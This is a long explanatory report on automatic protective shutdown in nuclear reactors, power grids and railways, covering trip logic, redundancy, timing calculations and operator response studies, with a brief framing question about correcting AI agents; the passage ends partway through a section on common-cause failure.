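# Automatic protective shutdown in nuclear reactors, power grids and railways, and what it implies for correcting AI

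## What automatic protective shutdown is

Automatic protective shutdown means that equipment stops a dangerous process without waiting for a person to decide. Nuclear reactors, power grids and railways all depend on it. Engineers call it a trip when a measured value crosses a limit and the equipment stops the process or disconnects the part at fault. A reactor trip, also called a scram, ends the nuclear chain reaction, usually by inserting all the control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going.

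Most trips are uneventful. On 23 April 2026, Unit 1 of the Hatch plant in Georgia was running at full power when the valves that admit steam to its main turbine closed over about a minute, for reasons the plant could not yet explain. Less steam could leave the reactor, so the pressure inside rose, and at 14:08 the reactor tripped. The plant notified the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that afternoon. According to the plant's account in NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 24, 2026* (2026), the trip "was not complex", all systems responded normally, and operators stabilized the plant.

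Hatch Unit 1 is a General Electric BWR/4 boiling water reactor. Idaho National Laboratory's *General Electric RPS System Description* describes the protection system for this type of reactor. Four sensors measure the pressure. Each sends its reading to a trip unit, which cuts the current to a relay, an electrically operated switch, when the reading reaches a preset limit. Further relays then cut the current to small valves that hold compressed air in place. The air bleeds away, larger valves open, and water stored under pressure pushes the control rods up into the core. Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, the laboratory's reference plant, has 185 rods, each with its own valves and its own store of water.

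The four sensors feed two trip systems, two sensors to each, and both systems must act before any rod moves, so one sensor cannot trigger a shutdown alone. High readings from two sensors feeding the same system give only a half trip, which does not move the rods.

High pressure strains the reactor vessel. It also collapses steam bubbles in the water around the fuel, which speeds up the chain reaction. Peach Bottom also has a trip for fast closure of the turbine control valves, so that the reactor can stop before the pressure climbs. At Hatch the valves closed slowly, which is probably why the pressure trip acted instead.

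### The parts of a trip

Protective shutdown systems in every field have the same basic parts. A sensor takes a measurement, and a setpoint fixes the value that triggers the trip. Decision logic determines whether enough sensors agree. An actuator (a valve, a circuit breaker, a brake) then brings the process to a safe state, where it can stay without causing harm. On a power grid, a protective relay detects a fault such as a short circuit and signals a circuit breaker to open. On a railway, automatic train protection (ATP) continuously compares a train's speed with the permitted speed and brakes if the driver does not.

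Some setpoints are fixed numbers. In a worked example from NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* (2009), a training text on pressurized water reactors, the limit is 2,385 pounds per square inch. When two of four channels measure a higher pressure, breakers cut the power to the rod drives and the rods fall into the core under their own weight.

Other setpoints change with the reactor's power level. NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008) describes reactors by another maker, Combustion Engineering, in which the setpoint for excess power is roughly 10 percentage points above the current level, up to a ceiling of 106.5 percent. The setpoint falls automatically when power falls but rises only when an operator presses a button, so an uncontrolled increase in power soon reaches it and trips the reactor.

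### Control and protection

A control system keeps a process running at its intended values. A protection system stops the process when the control system fails or cannot handle the conditions. At Hatch, the turbine valves are control equipment and the pressure trip is protection. The trip worked without any diagnosis of why the valves had closed.

US rules require reactor builders to separate the control system from the protection system, so that a control fault cannot disable the trip. Combustion Engineering gave each system its own detectors. Westinghouse let the control system use readings from the protection channels, but only through isolation amplifiers, which pass signals in one direction, so a short circuit on the control side does not affect the protection side.

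When a control system borrows signals from the protection system's sensors, one bad sensor can mislead it into causing a disturbance and, at the same time, disable one of the channels that should detect the disturbance. Separate detectors avoid this risk. The NRC explains that Westinghouse's protection system must therefore withstand a second, independent failure as well as the first.

### Missed trips and false trips

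A protection system can fail to trip when a trip is needed, which is called a failure on demand. It can also trip when there is no need, which is called a spurious trip.

Automatic shutdown failed twice within four days at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983. Each time, the protection system sent its signal but both trip breakers stayed closed, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear, after improper maintenance, in the relays that should have opened the breakers.

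NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 24, 2026* (2026) describes a recent case of the opposite error, though it involved valves and not control rods. On 25 May 2026, staff at a reactor running at full power were preparing to calibrate the power supplies of two radiation monitors. One monitor's trip unit was already powered down for repair. During the work, some of the valves that seal off the reactor's containment actuated, although no plant condition required it.

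Grid engineers use "dependability" to mean the certainty that a relay will operate when it should, and "security" to mean the certainty that it will not operate when it should not. Both definitions appear in *Protection System Reliability* (2009), a technical paper from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid.

A late trip also counts as an error. ReliabilityFirst is one of the regional bodies under NERC, and its *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) counts failing to operate, operating late and operating when not required as misoperations. In one of NERC's examples, breakers must isolate a nearby fault within 8 cycles of the alternating current, about 0.13 seconds, to keep a power station with three large generators stable.

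Lowering the rate of one error tends to raise the other, because the same adjustment moves both. Bring a setpoint closer to normal operation and the equipment catches real trouble sooner, but harmless fluctuations cross the limit more often. Adding equipment can have the same effect. Suppose a sensor channel has a 1 percent chance of missing a real emergency and a 1 percent chance of giving a false signal, and that two such channels fail independently:

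- If either channel can trip the process alone, a missed trip requires both to miss, a chance of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The chance of a false trip roughly doubles, to 2 percent.
- If both channels must agree, the figures change places. False trips become a 1 in 10,000 matter and missed trips rise to about 2 percent.

A third channel eases the trade-off. If any two of the three can trip the process, one faulty channel can neither cause a false trip nor block a real one, and on the same assumptions both errors fall to about 3 in 10,000. The NRC makes this argument, without the arithmetic, for the Combustion Engineering reactors, which have a fourth channel so that technicians can take one out for testing and still have three. The designer still has to choose how many channels must agree, which reduces one error at the expense of the other.

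Utilities often shift the balance between dependability (tripping when needed) and security (not tripping needlessly) in response to the latest mishap. Pond, Lu and Mack (2009), in *Dependability Versus Security*, describe this cycle from the standpoint of engineers at a utility and a relay manufacturer. A relay fails to trip, so the utility makes it more sensitive. Several years later the line trips needlessly, and the utility is inclined to undo the change. They argue that modern digital relays can deliver both qualities if utilities stop copying old settings into them. Their argument rests on engineering experience rather than a count of cases, and some of their remedies still have drawbacks. For instance, a delay of 5 to 7 cycles on the most sensitive settings prevents false trips but slows the response to the faintest faults.

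*Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*, from WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, treats a missed trip as more severe than an unnecessary one because the fault remains until more distant equipment clears it. In 2024, protection in ReliabilityFirst's region failed to disconnect a generator during a fault because of an error personnel had left after earlier work, and the fault could have damaged the generator. Unnecessary trips are by far the most common misoperation in the data behind Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*. They also matter because misoperations have historically made most cascading blackouts worse.

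### Fail-safe design

Designers of protective equipment must decide what happens when it loses power or signal. In a fail-safe design, the loss causes a trip. Reactor protection systems work this way. Current flows through their relays during normal operation, and cutting it trips the reactor, so a power supply failure has the same effect as a real emergency. NRC describes loss of input power as the most likely way for the Westinghouse system to fail, so it is the right failure to make safe. The drawback is more spurious activations, as with the unpowered radiation monitor of May 2026.

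This does not protect against mechanical failure. At Salem, the breakers received the signal but did not open because their parts were worn. Combustion Engineering's breakers have a second coil that opens the breaker when current reaches it, rather than when current is lost. General Electric's design also has backup valves that need power to act, so a loss of power disables the backup but triggers the main system.

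The General Electric design also includes a trip that preserves the ability to trip. As the rods move in, they displace water, which drains into a receiving volume. If that volume were already full, none of the rods could go in, so level switches shut the reactor down while there is still room for the water.

Grid protection generally needs power to act. A relay opens a breaker by sending current from a substation battery through a trip coil. Supplying that current is one of the battery's main purposes, according to *Combining Battery and AC Sources for More Reliable Control Power* (2020). NERC warns that, where the wiring is poor, the loss of one fuse or small breaker in the battery circuit can remove all the protection from a line or transformer. But if breakers were designed to open when they lost power, every dead battery would disconnect healthy equipment. Grid engineers rely instead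 on duplicate circuits and on relays at neighbouring substations, although the neighbouring relays clear the fault later and disconnect more of the network. Train brakes are closer to the reactor model, because on a conventional air-braked train, loss of pressure in the brake pipe applies the brakes.

### Latching, reset, bypass and override

Latching holds a trip in place after its trigger has cleared, until someone deliberately releases it. Reactor engineers call this seal-in, and grid engineers call it lockout. A reset is this deliberate release, which permits a restart. A bypass, or isolation, disables a protective function before it is needed. An override cancels or reduces a protective action after it has begun.

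A reset does not prove that the problem is over. In one case in NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 17, 2026* (2026), operators reset a reactor's trip signal. The feedwater pumps then ran erratically, and the falling water level triggered a second trip signal. The operators took manual control of the pumps, restored the water level and reset the signal again.

### The safe state in each field

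How well a trip protects a system depends on the state it leads to, and a scrammed reactor is still hot. Its fuel keeps producing decay heat because the fragments of split atoms remain radioactive after the chain reaction stops. *Decay Heat* (1992), a U.S. Department of Energy handbook chapter, describes this as a problem unique to nuclear power. The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) puts the heat at 6 to 7 percent of full power immediately after shutdown. According to the round figures in *Decay Heat*, a reactor that was operating at 1,000 megawatts still produces 70 megawatts immediately after shutdown, about 20 megawatts an hour later and 10 megawatts after a day.

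Something has to carry that heat away. Hatch was an easy case because every normal system was available, and steam flowed past the turbine to the condenser. NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 24, 2026* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a reactor tripped because it had lost its outside power supply. Emergency diesel generators had to start, injection systems had to keep water over the fuel, and relief valves had to control the pressure. The rods had gone in, but the shutdown was safe only because all this other equipment worked.

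When a relay disconnects equipment from a grid, it protects that equipment but can endanger the rest of the network. The power that a disconnected line was carrying shifts immediately to other lines, which may overload and trip too. Customers who disconnect themselves can also upset the balance between supply and demand. In February 2025, according to NERC figures in Utility Dive, data centres in the eastern United States and Canada cut their demand by 1.8 gigawatts after a single transmission fault. That may have protected their computers, but it left the grid with a sudden surplus of generation.

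Putting one system into a safe state can also create an emergency for another. On 29 December 2025, a lockout of the main generator at the McGuire plant in North Carolina tripped the reactor that was driving it (NRC, *Event Notification Report for December 31, 2025*, 2025).

A stopped train is the closest of the three to a true resting state, because it needs no cooling and passes no load to its neighbours. But it still occupies the track, so the trains behind it must stop too, and a train that halts in a tunnel or on a bridge may be hard to evacuate.

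### The question about AI, and the evidence

AI agents are AI models that take actions through connected tools and accounts, and they can complete many steps before a supervisor has read the first. A mechanism that does not wait for the supervisor might be able to correct an agent, but this depends partly on whether the agent has anything that corresponds to a setpoint, an independent actuator and a safe state.

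The engineering evidence on trips is of several kinds, which vary in strength. Design calculations predict what a trip will achieve if the plant behaves as its designers modelled it. Reliability theory gives failure rates like those in the two-channel example above, but these are wrong when channels fail together. Written standards show what regulators demand, though not whether operators comply. Full-scale tests on real reactors show actual behaviour, but only under the few conditions the experimenters chose. Operating statistics cover years of ordinary service. They measure false trips better than missed ones, because real demands are rare. Accident inquiries explain in detail how protection failed or how people defeated it, but they leave out the many occasions when the same equipment worked. For AI, the direct evidence comes from experiments and a small number of incidents, without the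 decades of service records available for reactors, grids and railways.

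## How reactors, grids and railways stop faster than people can

Every protective shutdown has a deadline. A short circuit close to a power station can throw a generator out of step with the grid in about a fifth of a second, which is too fast for anyone to respond. A reactor's control rods need to be most of the way in within a few seconds, and even trained operators often miss that deadline. A fast train takes about a minute to stop, which is much longer, but its brakes have to come on at the right place. Drivers manage this on almost every journey, and railways automate braking to cover the rare occasions when one does not.

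### From measurement to control rods

Designers of a reactor's automatic shutdown, or trip, first choose what to measure, since some quantities reveal trouble sooner than others. In *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, the nuclear engineer Lochbaum (2013) lists the usual triggers for a boiling water reactor. The reactor shuts down if its power is too high or climbs too fast, if the water in the vessel runs low, if pressure rises in the vessel or in the containment around it, or if valves close in the steam lines to the turbine. These triggers overlap. When a large pipe breaks, either the falling water level or the rising containment pressure may trip the reactor first, and when a smaller pipe breaks, the containment pressure does.

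When a control rod moves out by mistake, reactor power rises first. Pressure and temperature rise only after the extra heat has passed from the fuel into the water. Combustion Engineering reactors therefore have an overpower trip for surges that, according to the NRC, are too fast for the pressure-based trips to catch.

The trip units in those reactors compare each reading with two values, and reaching the lower one only sounds an alarm. For example, when the overpower setpoint is 30 percent, the alarm sounds at 26 percent, and an operator who is raising power on purpose then raises both values. If nobody raises them and two channels reach 30 percent, the trip breakers open and the rods fall.

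The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which contains the safety analysis of a Westinghouse pressurized water reactor, divides a trip into two intervals. The first runs from the moment the plant reaches the trip condition until the rods are free to fall, and covers the instruments, the breakers and the release of the rods. The analysis allows 0.9 seconds for this when the trigger is high neutron flux, the most direct measure of reactor power, and 2.0 seconds when it is pressure, temperature or water level. The second interval is the fall of the rods. With the coolant pumps running, the rods take 2.47 seconds to cover the first 85 percent of their travel, so a high-power trip takes about 3.4 seconds to reach that point and a high-pressure trip about 4.5. If all the pumps are slowing to a stop, less water pushes up against the rods and they fall the same distance in 2.09 seconds.

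These design assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The nominal setpoint for high power is 109 percent, but the analysis assumes that the trip comes only at 118 percent, to allow for instrument errors. It also assumes that the core produces most of its power near the bottom, which the falling rods reach last. Startup tests must show that the real instrument delays are no longer than the assumed ones. A real trip is probably faster than the calculated one.

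In boiling water reactors, water pressure drives the control rods up against gravity. One US plant's operating limits require every rod to reach 90 percent insertion within 7 seconds, and the three fastest rods in each group of four to average 3.8 seconds or less. Insertion can take far longer when the hydraulics fail. Lochbaum recounts that at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama, the protection system sent its signal correctly, but the shutdown took four attempts over nearly 15 minutes.

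General Design Criterion 20, part of the US federal licensing rules, requires a reactor to have a protection system that starts the shutdown automatically, so designers cannot leave the first response to operators. The system must act soon enough to keep the fuel within its design limits during any disturbance the plant is likely to meet in its lifetime. It must also detect accidents and start the other safety equipment.

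### Why a few seconds are enough

A trip that takes several seconds can work only because some of the neutrons in a reactor appear late. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. More than 99 percent of these are prompt neutrons, which emerge almost instantly and, in a water-cooled reactor, cause the next round of fissions within about a ten-thousandth of a second. The remaining 0.65 percent are delayed neutrons, which come from fragments of the split nuclei that decay on average about 13 seconds later. In a steady reactor each fission leads to exactly one more, counting both kinds of neutron.

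Suppose an error makes each generation of neutrons 0.1 percent larger than the last. If every neutron were prompt, a new generation would appear every 0.0001 seconds, and the power would grow by a factor of about 22,000 in one second, too fast for any mechanical device to respond. When a reactor needs delayed neutrons to sustain its chain reaction, the power rises much more slowly, because they stretch the average interval between generations to about 0.085 seconds. The same error then makes the power jump by about 18 percent, after which it takes roughly a minute to grow by a further factor of 2.7. A control system can correct that, and a trip with a two-second delay has plenty of time to act.

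This margin disappears if the error exceeds 0.65 percent. The chain reaction can then grow on prompt neutrons alone, a condition engineers call prompt critical. At 0.1 percent beyond that point, with nothing else to restrain it, the power would increase about 8,000-fold in the 0.9 seconds before the AP1000's rods began to fall. Designers try to make such an error impossible, for example by limiting how much any one rod can add. If it happens anyway, they rely on the fuel, which absorbs more neutrons without fission as it heats up.

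Delayed neutrons also slow the shutdown. The AP1000 analysis assumes that the inserted rods reduce the multiplication by 4 percent. That cuts the fission power to about a seventh almost immediately, and the rest fades over several minutes as the remaining fragments release their neutrons. Decay heat adds to this power.

### Finding the fault on a grid

A reactor trip stops one machine, but grid protection has to locate the faulty part of a network and disconnect it while leaving the rest in service. Methods for doing this differ in speed.

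An overcurrent relay trips a breaker when the current exceeds a setting, and it acts sooner when the excess is larger. On one common international curve, with a typical adjustment, a current of twice the setting trips the breaker after 1.0 second and ten times the setting after 0.3 seconds. Engineers set each relay along a line to wait about 0.3 seconds longer than the next one away from the source, so that the relay nearest the fault acts first. The method is cheap and needs no communication, but the delays add up and are longest next to the source, where fault currents are highest.

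Distance relays avoid much of this delay. Such a relay divides the voltage at its end of a line by the current flowing into the line. The result is an impedance, and since a line's impedance grows with its length, the figure indicates how far away the fault is. If a 100-kilometre line has an impedance of 40 ohms and the relay measures 20, the fault is about 50 kilometres away. Engineers then divide the relay's reach into zones:

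- Zone 1 covers roughly the first 80 percent of the line, and the relay trips there with no deliberate delay. It stops short of the far end because a small measuring error could otherwise trip the line for a fault on the next one.
- Zone 2 reaches past the far end, to 120 percent of the line or more. The relay waits 0.3 to 0.5 seconds so that the next line's own relay can act first.
- Zone 3 reaches further still, often across the whole of the next line, with a delay of a second or more. It is there as a backup.

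A zone 2 delay may be too long for a fault in the last fifth of the line, so the relays at the two ends often exchange signals that let both trip at once. Heavy load combined with low voltage produces a low impedance reading, as a fault does, so a zone 3 relay can disconnect a healthy line when the grid most needs it. This has happened in several blackouts.

A differential relay compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it. In a healthy line the two match, and in a healthy transformer they match after a correction for the change in voltage. A large difference means current is escaping into a fault between the two measuring points. The relay can act without a deliberate delay because a fault elsewhere produces almost no difference. On a long line, though, it depends on a communication link between the ends. The two measurements also never match perfectly,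 particularly during heavy faults, so engineers set the relay to require a larger difference when more current is flowing through the equipment.

A modern transmission relay takes one or two cycles of the alternating current to detect a close fault, and the breaker takes two or three more to interrupt the current. At 60 cycles a second, this takes 0.05 to 0.08 seconds in total. The signal that trips the breaker also starts a backup timer of perhaps 0.1 to 0.15 seconds. If the breaker sticks, the timer runs out and opens all the neighbouring breakers that feed the fault. These breakers also need time to open, so a fault that requires the backup can last 0.2 seconds or more.

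### How long a generator can wait

Whether 0.2 seconds is too long depends on the generators nearby. Each one turns in step with the grid, and its rotor leads the grid's voltage by an angle, δ. The power it delivers is Pmax × sin δ, where Pmax is the most that the connecting network can carry. If a generator delivers its full rated power (1 per unit) at an angle of 30 degrees, Pmax must be 2 per unit, because sin 30° is 0.5.

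Now suppose that a short circuit at the generator's terminals prevents any power from leaving. The turbine keeps pushing with 1 per unit, and all of that goes into speeding up the rotor. The swing equation gives the result:

(2H/ω) × (angular acceleration) = mechanical power − electrical power

Here ω is the normal electrical speed, 377 radians per second at 60 hertz. H is the inertia constant, the energy stored in the spinning rotor divided by the rated power. A value of 5 seconds means the rotor stores as much energy as the generator delivers in five seconds at full output. With H = 5 and no electrical output, the acceleration is 377/10, or 37.7 radians per second squared. After t seconds of fault, the angle has grown by ½ × 37.7 × t².

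When the breakers clear the fault and the original network returns, the generator can deliver power again. At its larger angle it delivers more than the turbine supplies, so the rotor slows down. But the angle keeps growing as long as the rotor is running faster than the grid. If it passes 150 degrees, where sin δ has fallen back to 0.5, the turbine again supplies more than the generator can deliver, the rotor speeds up, and the generator loses step with the grid.

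The equal-area method finds the latest safe moment by comparing two amounts of energy. On a graph of power against angle, the energy that the rotor gains during the fault is the area 1 × (δc − 30°), where δc is the angle at which the fault clears and angles are in radians. The most energy it can lose afterwards is the area between the curve 2 sin δ and the turbine's constant 1, from δc to 150 degrees. At the limit the two areas are equal, which gives:

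cos δc = (1/2) × (150° − 30° in radians) + cos 150° = 1.047 − 0.866 = 0.181

The critical angle δc is therefore about 80 degrees, or 1.39 radians. The rotor started at 0.52 radians, so it has 0.87 radians to travel, which takes t = √(2 × 0.87 / 37.7), or about 0.21 seconds (13 cycles).

Normal clearing takes 0.05 to 0.08 seconds, well within the critical clearing time. Backup clearing after a stuck breaker barely meets that limit or exceeds it. The example is also optimistic in assuming that the network can carry as much power after the fault as before, since clearing a fault usually means losing the faulty line. If the remaining network can carry only 1.5 per unit instead of 2, the critical angle drops to about 59 degrees and the critical clearing time to 0.16 seconds. Halving the inertia in the original case cuts the time to 0.15 seconds. Both results are close to the 0.13 seconds in NERC's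 example of a power station with three large generators.

In other respects the example is harsh. Most real faults involve only one of the three phases, so some power still flows and the generator has more time. The model also leaves out voltage regulators and damping, and it treats the rest of the grid as fixed. Engineers use computer simulations to choose actual settings. Even with these details included, a person would be too slow, because just pressing a button when a light comes on takes about a quarter of a second.

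### Shedding load to save the grid

A sudden loss of generation allows slightly more time. Demand exceeds supply, and the difference is drawn from the energy stored in the spinning rotors, so they slow down together and the frequency falls. The initial rate of fall is the shortfall, as a fraction of the generation still running, multiplied by the normal frequency and divided by 2H. With a 10 percent shortfall and an average H of 5 seconds, a 60-hertz grid loses 0.6 hertz per second. It reaches 59.5 hertz in about 0.8 seconds and, if nothing intervenes, 58 hertz in just over 3 seconds.

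Power stations cannot run for long at low frequency without risking damage to their turbines, so their own relays eventually disconnect them, which deepens the shortfall. Under-frequency load shedding is meant to act before this happens. Relays at substations measure the frequency locally and disconnect customers without needing an order from a control room. They disconnect a first block at a preset value, often 59.5 or 59.3 hertz in North America, and further blocks at lower values if the frequency keeps falling.

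The real decline is usually slower than calculated here, because many motors draw less power as they slow down and turbine governors add output within seconds. Large grids also rarely lose a tenth of their generation at once. Load shedding matters most when a grid breaks into islands and one of them has too few power stations for its customers.

### Where a train must start to brake

A train at 200 km/h is moving at 55.6 metres per second. If its brakes slow it by 0.9 metres per second every second, it needs about 1.7 kilometres (55.6² / (2 × 0.9) metres) and 62 seconds to stop. Each second of delay before braking adds 56 metres.

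Those 56 metres matter because a braking train loses most of its speed near the end of its stopping distance. A train that starts braking one second late is still doing 36 km/h at the point where it should have stopped, and one that starts five seconds late passes that point at about 80 km/h. Drivers cannot reliably see 1.7 kilometres ahead, so railways place caution signals well before the stop signal. The protective systems differ in what they do when a driver passes the caution signal without slowing down.

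Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) warns the driver and leaves the braking to them. Magnets lie between the rails about 180 metres before a signal. If the signal is clear, a bell or chime sounds in the cab. Otherwise a horn sounds, and the emergency brake comes on unless the driver presses a button within two to three seconds. Pressing the button silences the horn and turns a display in the cab yellow and black as a reminder. The magnets are fail-safe. A permanent magnet always starts the warning, and an electromagnet that is powered only when the signal is clear cancels it, so a power failure produces a warning.

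The button is also the weakness of AWS. Pressing it shows that the driver is alert enough to do so, but doesn't slow the train, and AWS then does nothing more at that signal. The horn is the same for caution and stop signals, and a driver following another train on a busy line may cancel it at one signal after another, which can become a habit.

The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which Britain added to AWS, brakes the train at fixed points whether or not the driver has pressed the AWS button. One pair of transmitter loops at the signal applies the brakes of any train that passes the signal at red. Another pair, some distance before the signal, checks the train's speed. Its first loop starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out, the brakes come on. With a timer of about one second and loops 20 metres apart, any train faster than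 about 72 km/h will trigger the brakes.

Nothing checks the train between the loops. A driver can pass the speed check just under the limit and then accelerate, and the only remaining protection is the pair of loops at the signal. British railways normally keep a stretch of about 180 metres clear beyond a stop signal. Braking at 0.9 metres per second squared, a train can stop in that distance only from 65 km/h or less. TPWS was a compromise for a network that could not quickly get anything better. It reduces the consequences of many errors but does not prevent all of them.

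Automatic train protection (ATP) closes the gaps by checking the speed continuously. A computer on the train receives the distance to the next stopping point and the speed limits along the way. It combines these with data on how well the train brakes to calculate a braking curve, which shows the highest speed at each point that still allows the train to stop in time. For the train in the example, the curve allows 153 km/h at 1,000 metres from the stopping point, 108 km/h at 500 metres and 48 km/h at 100 metres. A driver who comes too close to the curve gets a warning. If the speed stays too high, the computer applies the brakes.

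The European Train Control System is a standard form of ATP, designed to let trains cross borders without changing equipment. Trains receive permission to proceed from beacons on the track or, in the more advanced versions, by radio. Wheel sensors measure the distance travelled, and the beacons correct the errors that build up. The system uses several curves, one inside another, because the brakes take time to build up force and the speed measurement may be slightly wrong. At 200 km/h, a train travels 111 metres during two seconds of brake build-up, so the system has to intervene that much earlier.

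Positive Train Control (PTC) does the same job in the United States. Congress required it in 2008 on main lines that carry passengers or certain hazardous materials, and the railroads finished installing it at the end of 2020. The law requires PTC to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into work zones and movement through a switch in the wrong position. Most systems combine satellite positioning, radio and a track database on the locomotive. The braking curve is harder to calculate for freight trains, because a long one may need well over a mile to stop and its braking depends on its load. A cautious curve stops some trains earlier than necessary, which reduces the line's capacity.

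### When designers may rely on operators

Reactors also need slower actions after the trip. In some older pressurized water reactors, operators had to switch the emergency cooling pumps to a new source of water before a storage tank ran dry. Designers have to decide which of these actions to automate based on how long an operator needs.

The American standard on this question is ANSI/ANS-58.8, from the American National Standards Institute and the American Nuclear Society. Its first edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), contains time tests that determine whether an operator may perform a safety action or the designer must automate it. In an earlier draft of the tests, the designer took the time from the start of a fault until the plant would exceed a design limit, then subtracted the time before the first alarm and the time the safety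 equipment needed to take effect. The remaining time had to cover a fixed period for the operators to recover from the surprise and work out what had happened, plus at least 45 seconds for each switch or valve they operated. The fixed period was 5 minutes for relatively common faults, 10 for infrequent ones and 20 for the most severe.

Suppose a fault would breach a limit after 12 minutes, the alarm sounds after 30 seconds, and the equipment needs 2 minutes. That leaves the operators 9.5 minutes. For a four-step task, they need 5 + 3 = 8 minutes if the fault is a common one, so they are allowed to do it. If the fault belongs to the infrequent class, they need 13 minutes, so the designer has to automate the task.

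The draft's figures rested largely on judgement, so the NRC paid for experiments to check them. In *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) tested 24 teams from three utilities on ten faults in a replica of a boiling water reactor's control room. The operators were on a refresher course and did not know which fault was coming. A computer checked the position of every switch four times a second, and the researchers measured the time from the first cue, usually an alarm, to the first significant action.

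| Simulated fault | Mean time to first action | 95 percent of teams act within | Draft's fixed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel element damage | 7 s | 22 s | 20 min |
| Loss of shutdown cooling | 7 s | 57 s | 5 min |
| Feedwater pump failure | 10 s | 55 s | 5 min |
| Feedwater controller failure | 12 s | 69 s | 5 min |
| Loss of outside power | 12 s | 55 s | 10 min |
| Turbine trip | 17 s | 54 s | 5 min |
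| Condenser tube leak | 75 s | 322 s | 5 min |
| Relief valve failure | 89 s | 350 s | 10 min |
| Radioactivity in cooling water | 112 s | 297 s | 5 min |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 185 s | 387 s | 5 min |

The means are geometric, so a few very slow teams affect them less, and the 95 percent figures come from curves the researchers fitted to the data. Eight of the ten faults fell within the draft's period, although the radioactivity alarm did so by only 3 seconds. The two that exceeded it were supposedly among the easier ones. For the loss of condenser vacuum, timing started before any alarm, when the only sign was a slow drop in the generator's output.

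Response times depended more on how clearly the control room displayed the problem and whether the fault called for immediate action than on how severe the fault was. The most severe fault on the list produced one of the fastest responses. Responding to the relief valve failure took a long time partly because someone had to leave the main control board and read a recorder on a back panel. Beare and colleagues therefore questioned the draft's practice of allowing more time for more severe faults, but they had only three faults from the two upper classes and called their evidence too sparse to be conclusive.

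Even the quick responses were slow compared with a reactor trip. When the feedwater controller failed, the water level rose so fast that the reactor tripped before eight of the 23 teams in that exercise had the fault under control. In the fuel damage and outside power exercises, the reactor had already tripped automatically, and the operators were dealing with the aftermath. After a first action, operators still have to finish the task, and the researchers found, on limited data, that teams left out more than 5 percent of the required steps.

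Real operators would probably be slower. The teams were in a simulator, expected something to go wrong, and had four or five members, while a real control room usually had two or three people for each reactor. The researchers doubted that the exercises reproduced the stress of a serious accident and planned to compare their results with records from operating plants. A companion study of pressurized water reactors, *Criteria for safety-related nuclear power plant operator actions*, used the same method with ten teams and seven faults, so it has similar limits.

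The NRC did not turn this research into a rule. NRC's *Item B-17* records its attempt to estimate what more automation would achieve. The staff assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 under the stress of the first minutes and once in 1,000 later on. They warned that a more detailed analysis could change the balance of benefit and cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. The issue dated from 1978 and ended with no new requirements after a staff proposal in 2000. The staff concluded that better training, simulators that matched each plant and emergency procedures organized by symptoms had by then dealt with the concern. ANSI/ANS-58.8 has moved towards checking what operators can do. Its latest edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how plants should calculate,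 validate and track the times of manual actions.

According to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, safety systems should start automatically for any fast-acting fault, and nobody should have to intervene for about 30 minutes. This period starts when the control room first shows that a safety system has to act. Western European regulators also use 30 minutes but count from the start of the fault, which is slightly less demanding when the alarm comes late. International guidance gives 30 minutes as an example for control room actions and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

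A British designer who wants to rely on an operator has to show that the operator will complete the action in time for it to work. If analysis indicates that the operators would be ready after 12 minutes, the designer still may not count on them before 30, which leaves 18 minutes as a margin for error in the analysis. If they would need 40 minutes, the designer has to use 40. Operators may act earlier to support a safety system, but the plant's safety may not depend on their doing so.

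ONR says the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The figure is meant to make designers provide large enough safety systems, for example enough stored cooling water to last until someone has had time to think. It is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when there are many alarms and the situation is unclear. The 1982 experiments neither confirm nor refute this, because they mainly measured how soon teams acted and produced little data on whether they acted correctly.

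Some newer designs can go well beyond 30 minutes without operator action. For faults in which the AP1000's passive heat exchanger starts, its safety analysis requires no operator action to keep the plant stable. The analysis includes one wrong or missing operator action on safety equipment as a possible failure, but excludes errors of thinking that could lead to several wrong actions in a row.

The British rule also has exceptions. Older plants can justify earlier operator action case by case, and ONR accepts that some tasks are simple enough for a much faster response. Its example is a crane driver who is already holding the controls when an alarm sounds. The driver can see what is wrong, only a few things can go wrong, and the right response is always to stop the crane.

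## How redundancy, independence and diversity make a trip reliable

Automatic equipment can meet deadlines that people cannot, but only if it works when needed. Its sensors, relays and computers are ordinary parts that each fail occasionally. Duplicating them is easy, but keeping the duplicates from failing together is much harder, and most of the rules and disputes about reactor protection concern this problem.

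### Voting and its arithmetic

A channel is a sensor and the electronics that compare its reading with the setpoint. Its chance of missing a real emergency depends partly on how often technicians test it, because a channel that breaks silently stays broken until somebody notices. If a channel breaks about once in 50 years and technicians test it once a year, the fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the channel is broken about 1 percent of the time. Monthly tests would bring that below 0.1 percent.

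Take the 1 percent figure, p = 0.01, and suppose that channels fail independently. When two of three channels must agree, the trip fails if two or more of them miss:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000298, or about 3 in 10,000

When two of four must agree, it fails only if three or more miss:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.00000397, or about 4 in a million

The fourth channel makes missed trips 75 times rarer. It also doubles the number of false trips, because six pairs of channels could both signal a trip by mistake, instead of three.

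The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that channels fail independently. Technicians may calibrate every channel with the same faulty instrument, or the maker may have built them all with the same bad part. At Salem in 1983, both trip breakers stuck for the same reason. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and the simplest way to model it is to assume that some share of channel failures affects every channel at once. If that share is 5 percent, it adds 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000, to the chance of a missed trip, however many channels there are.

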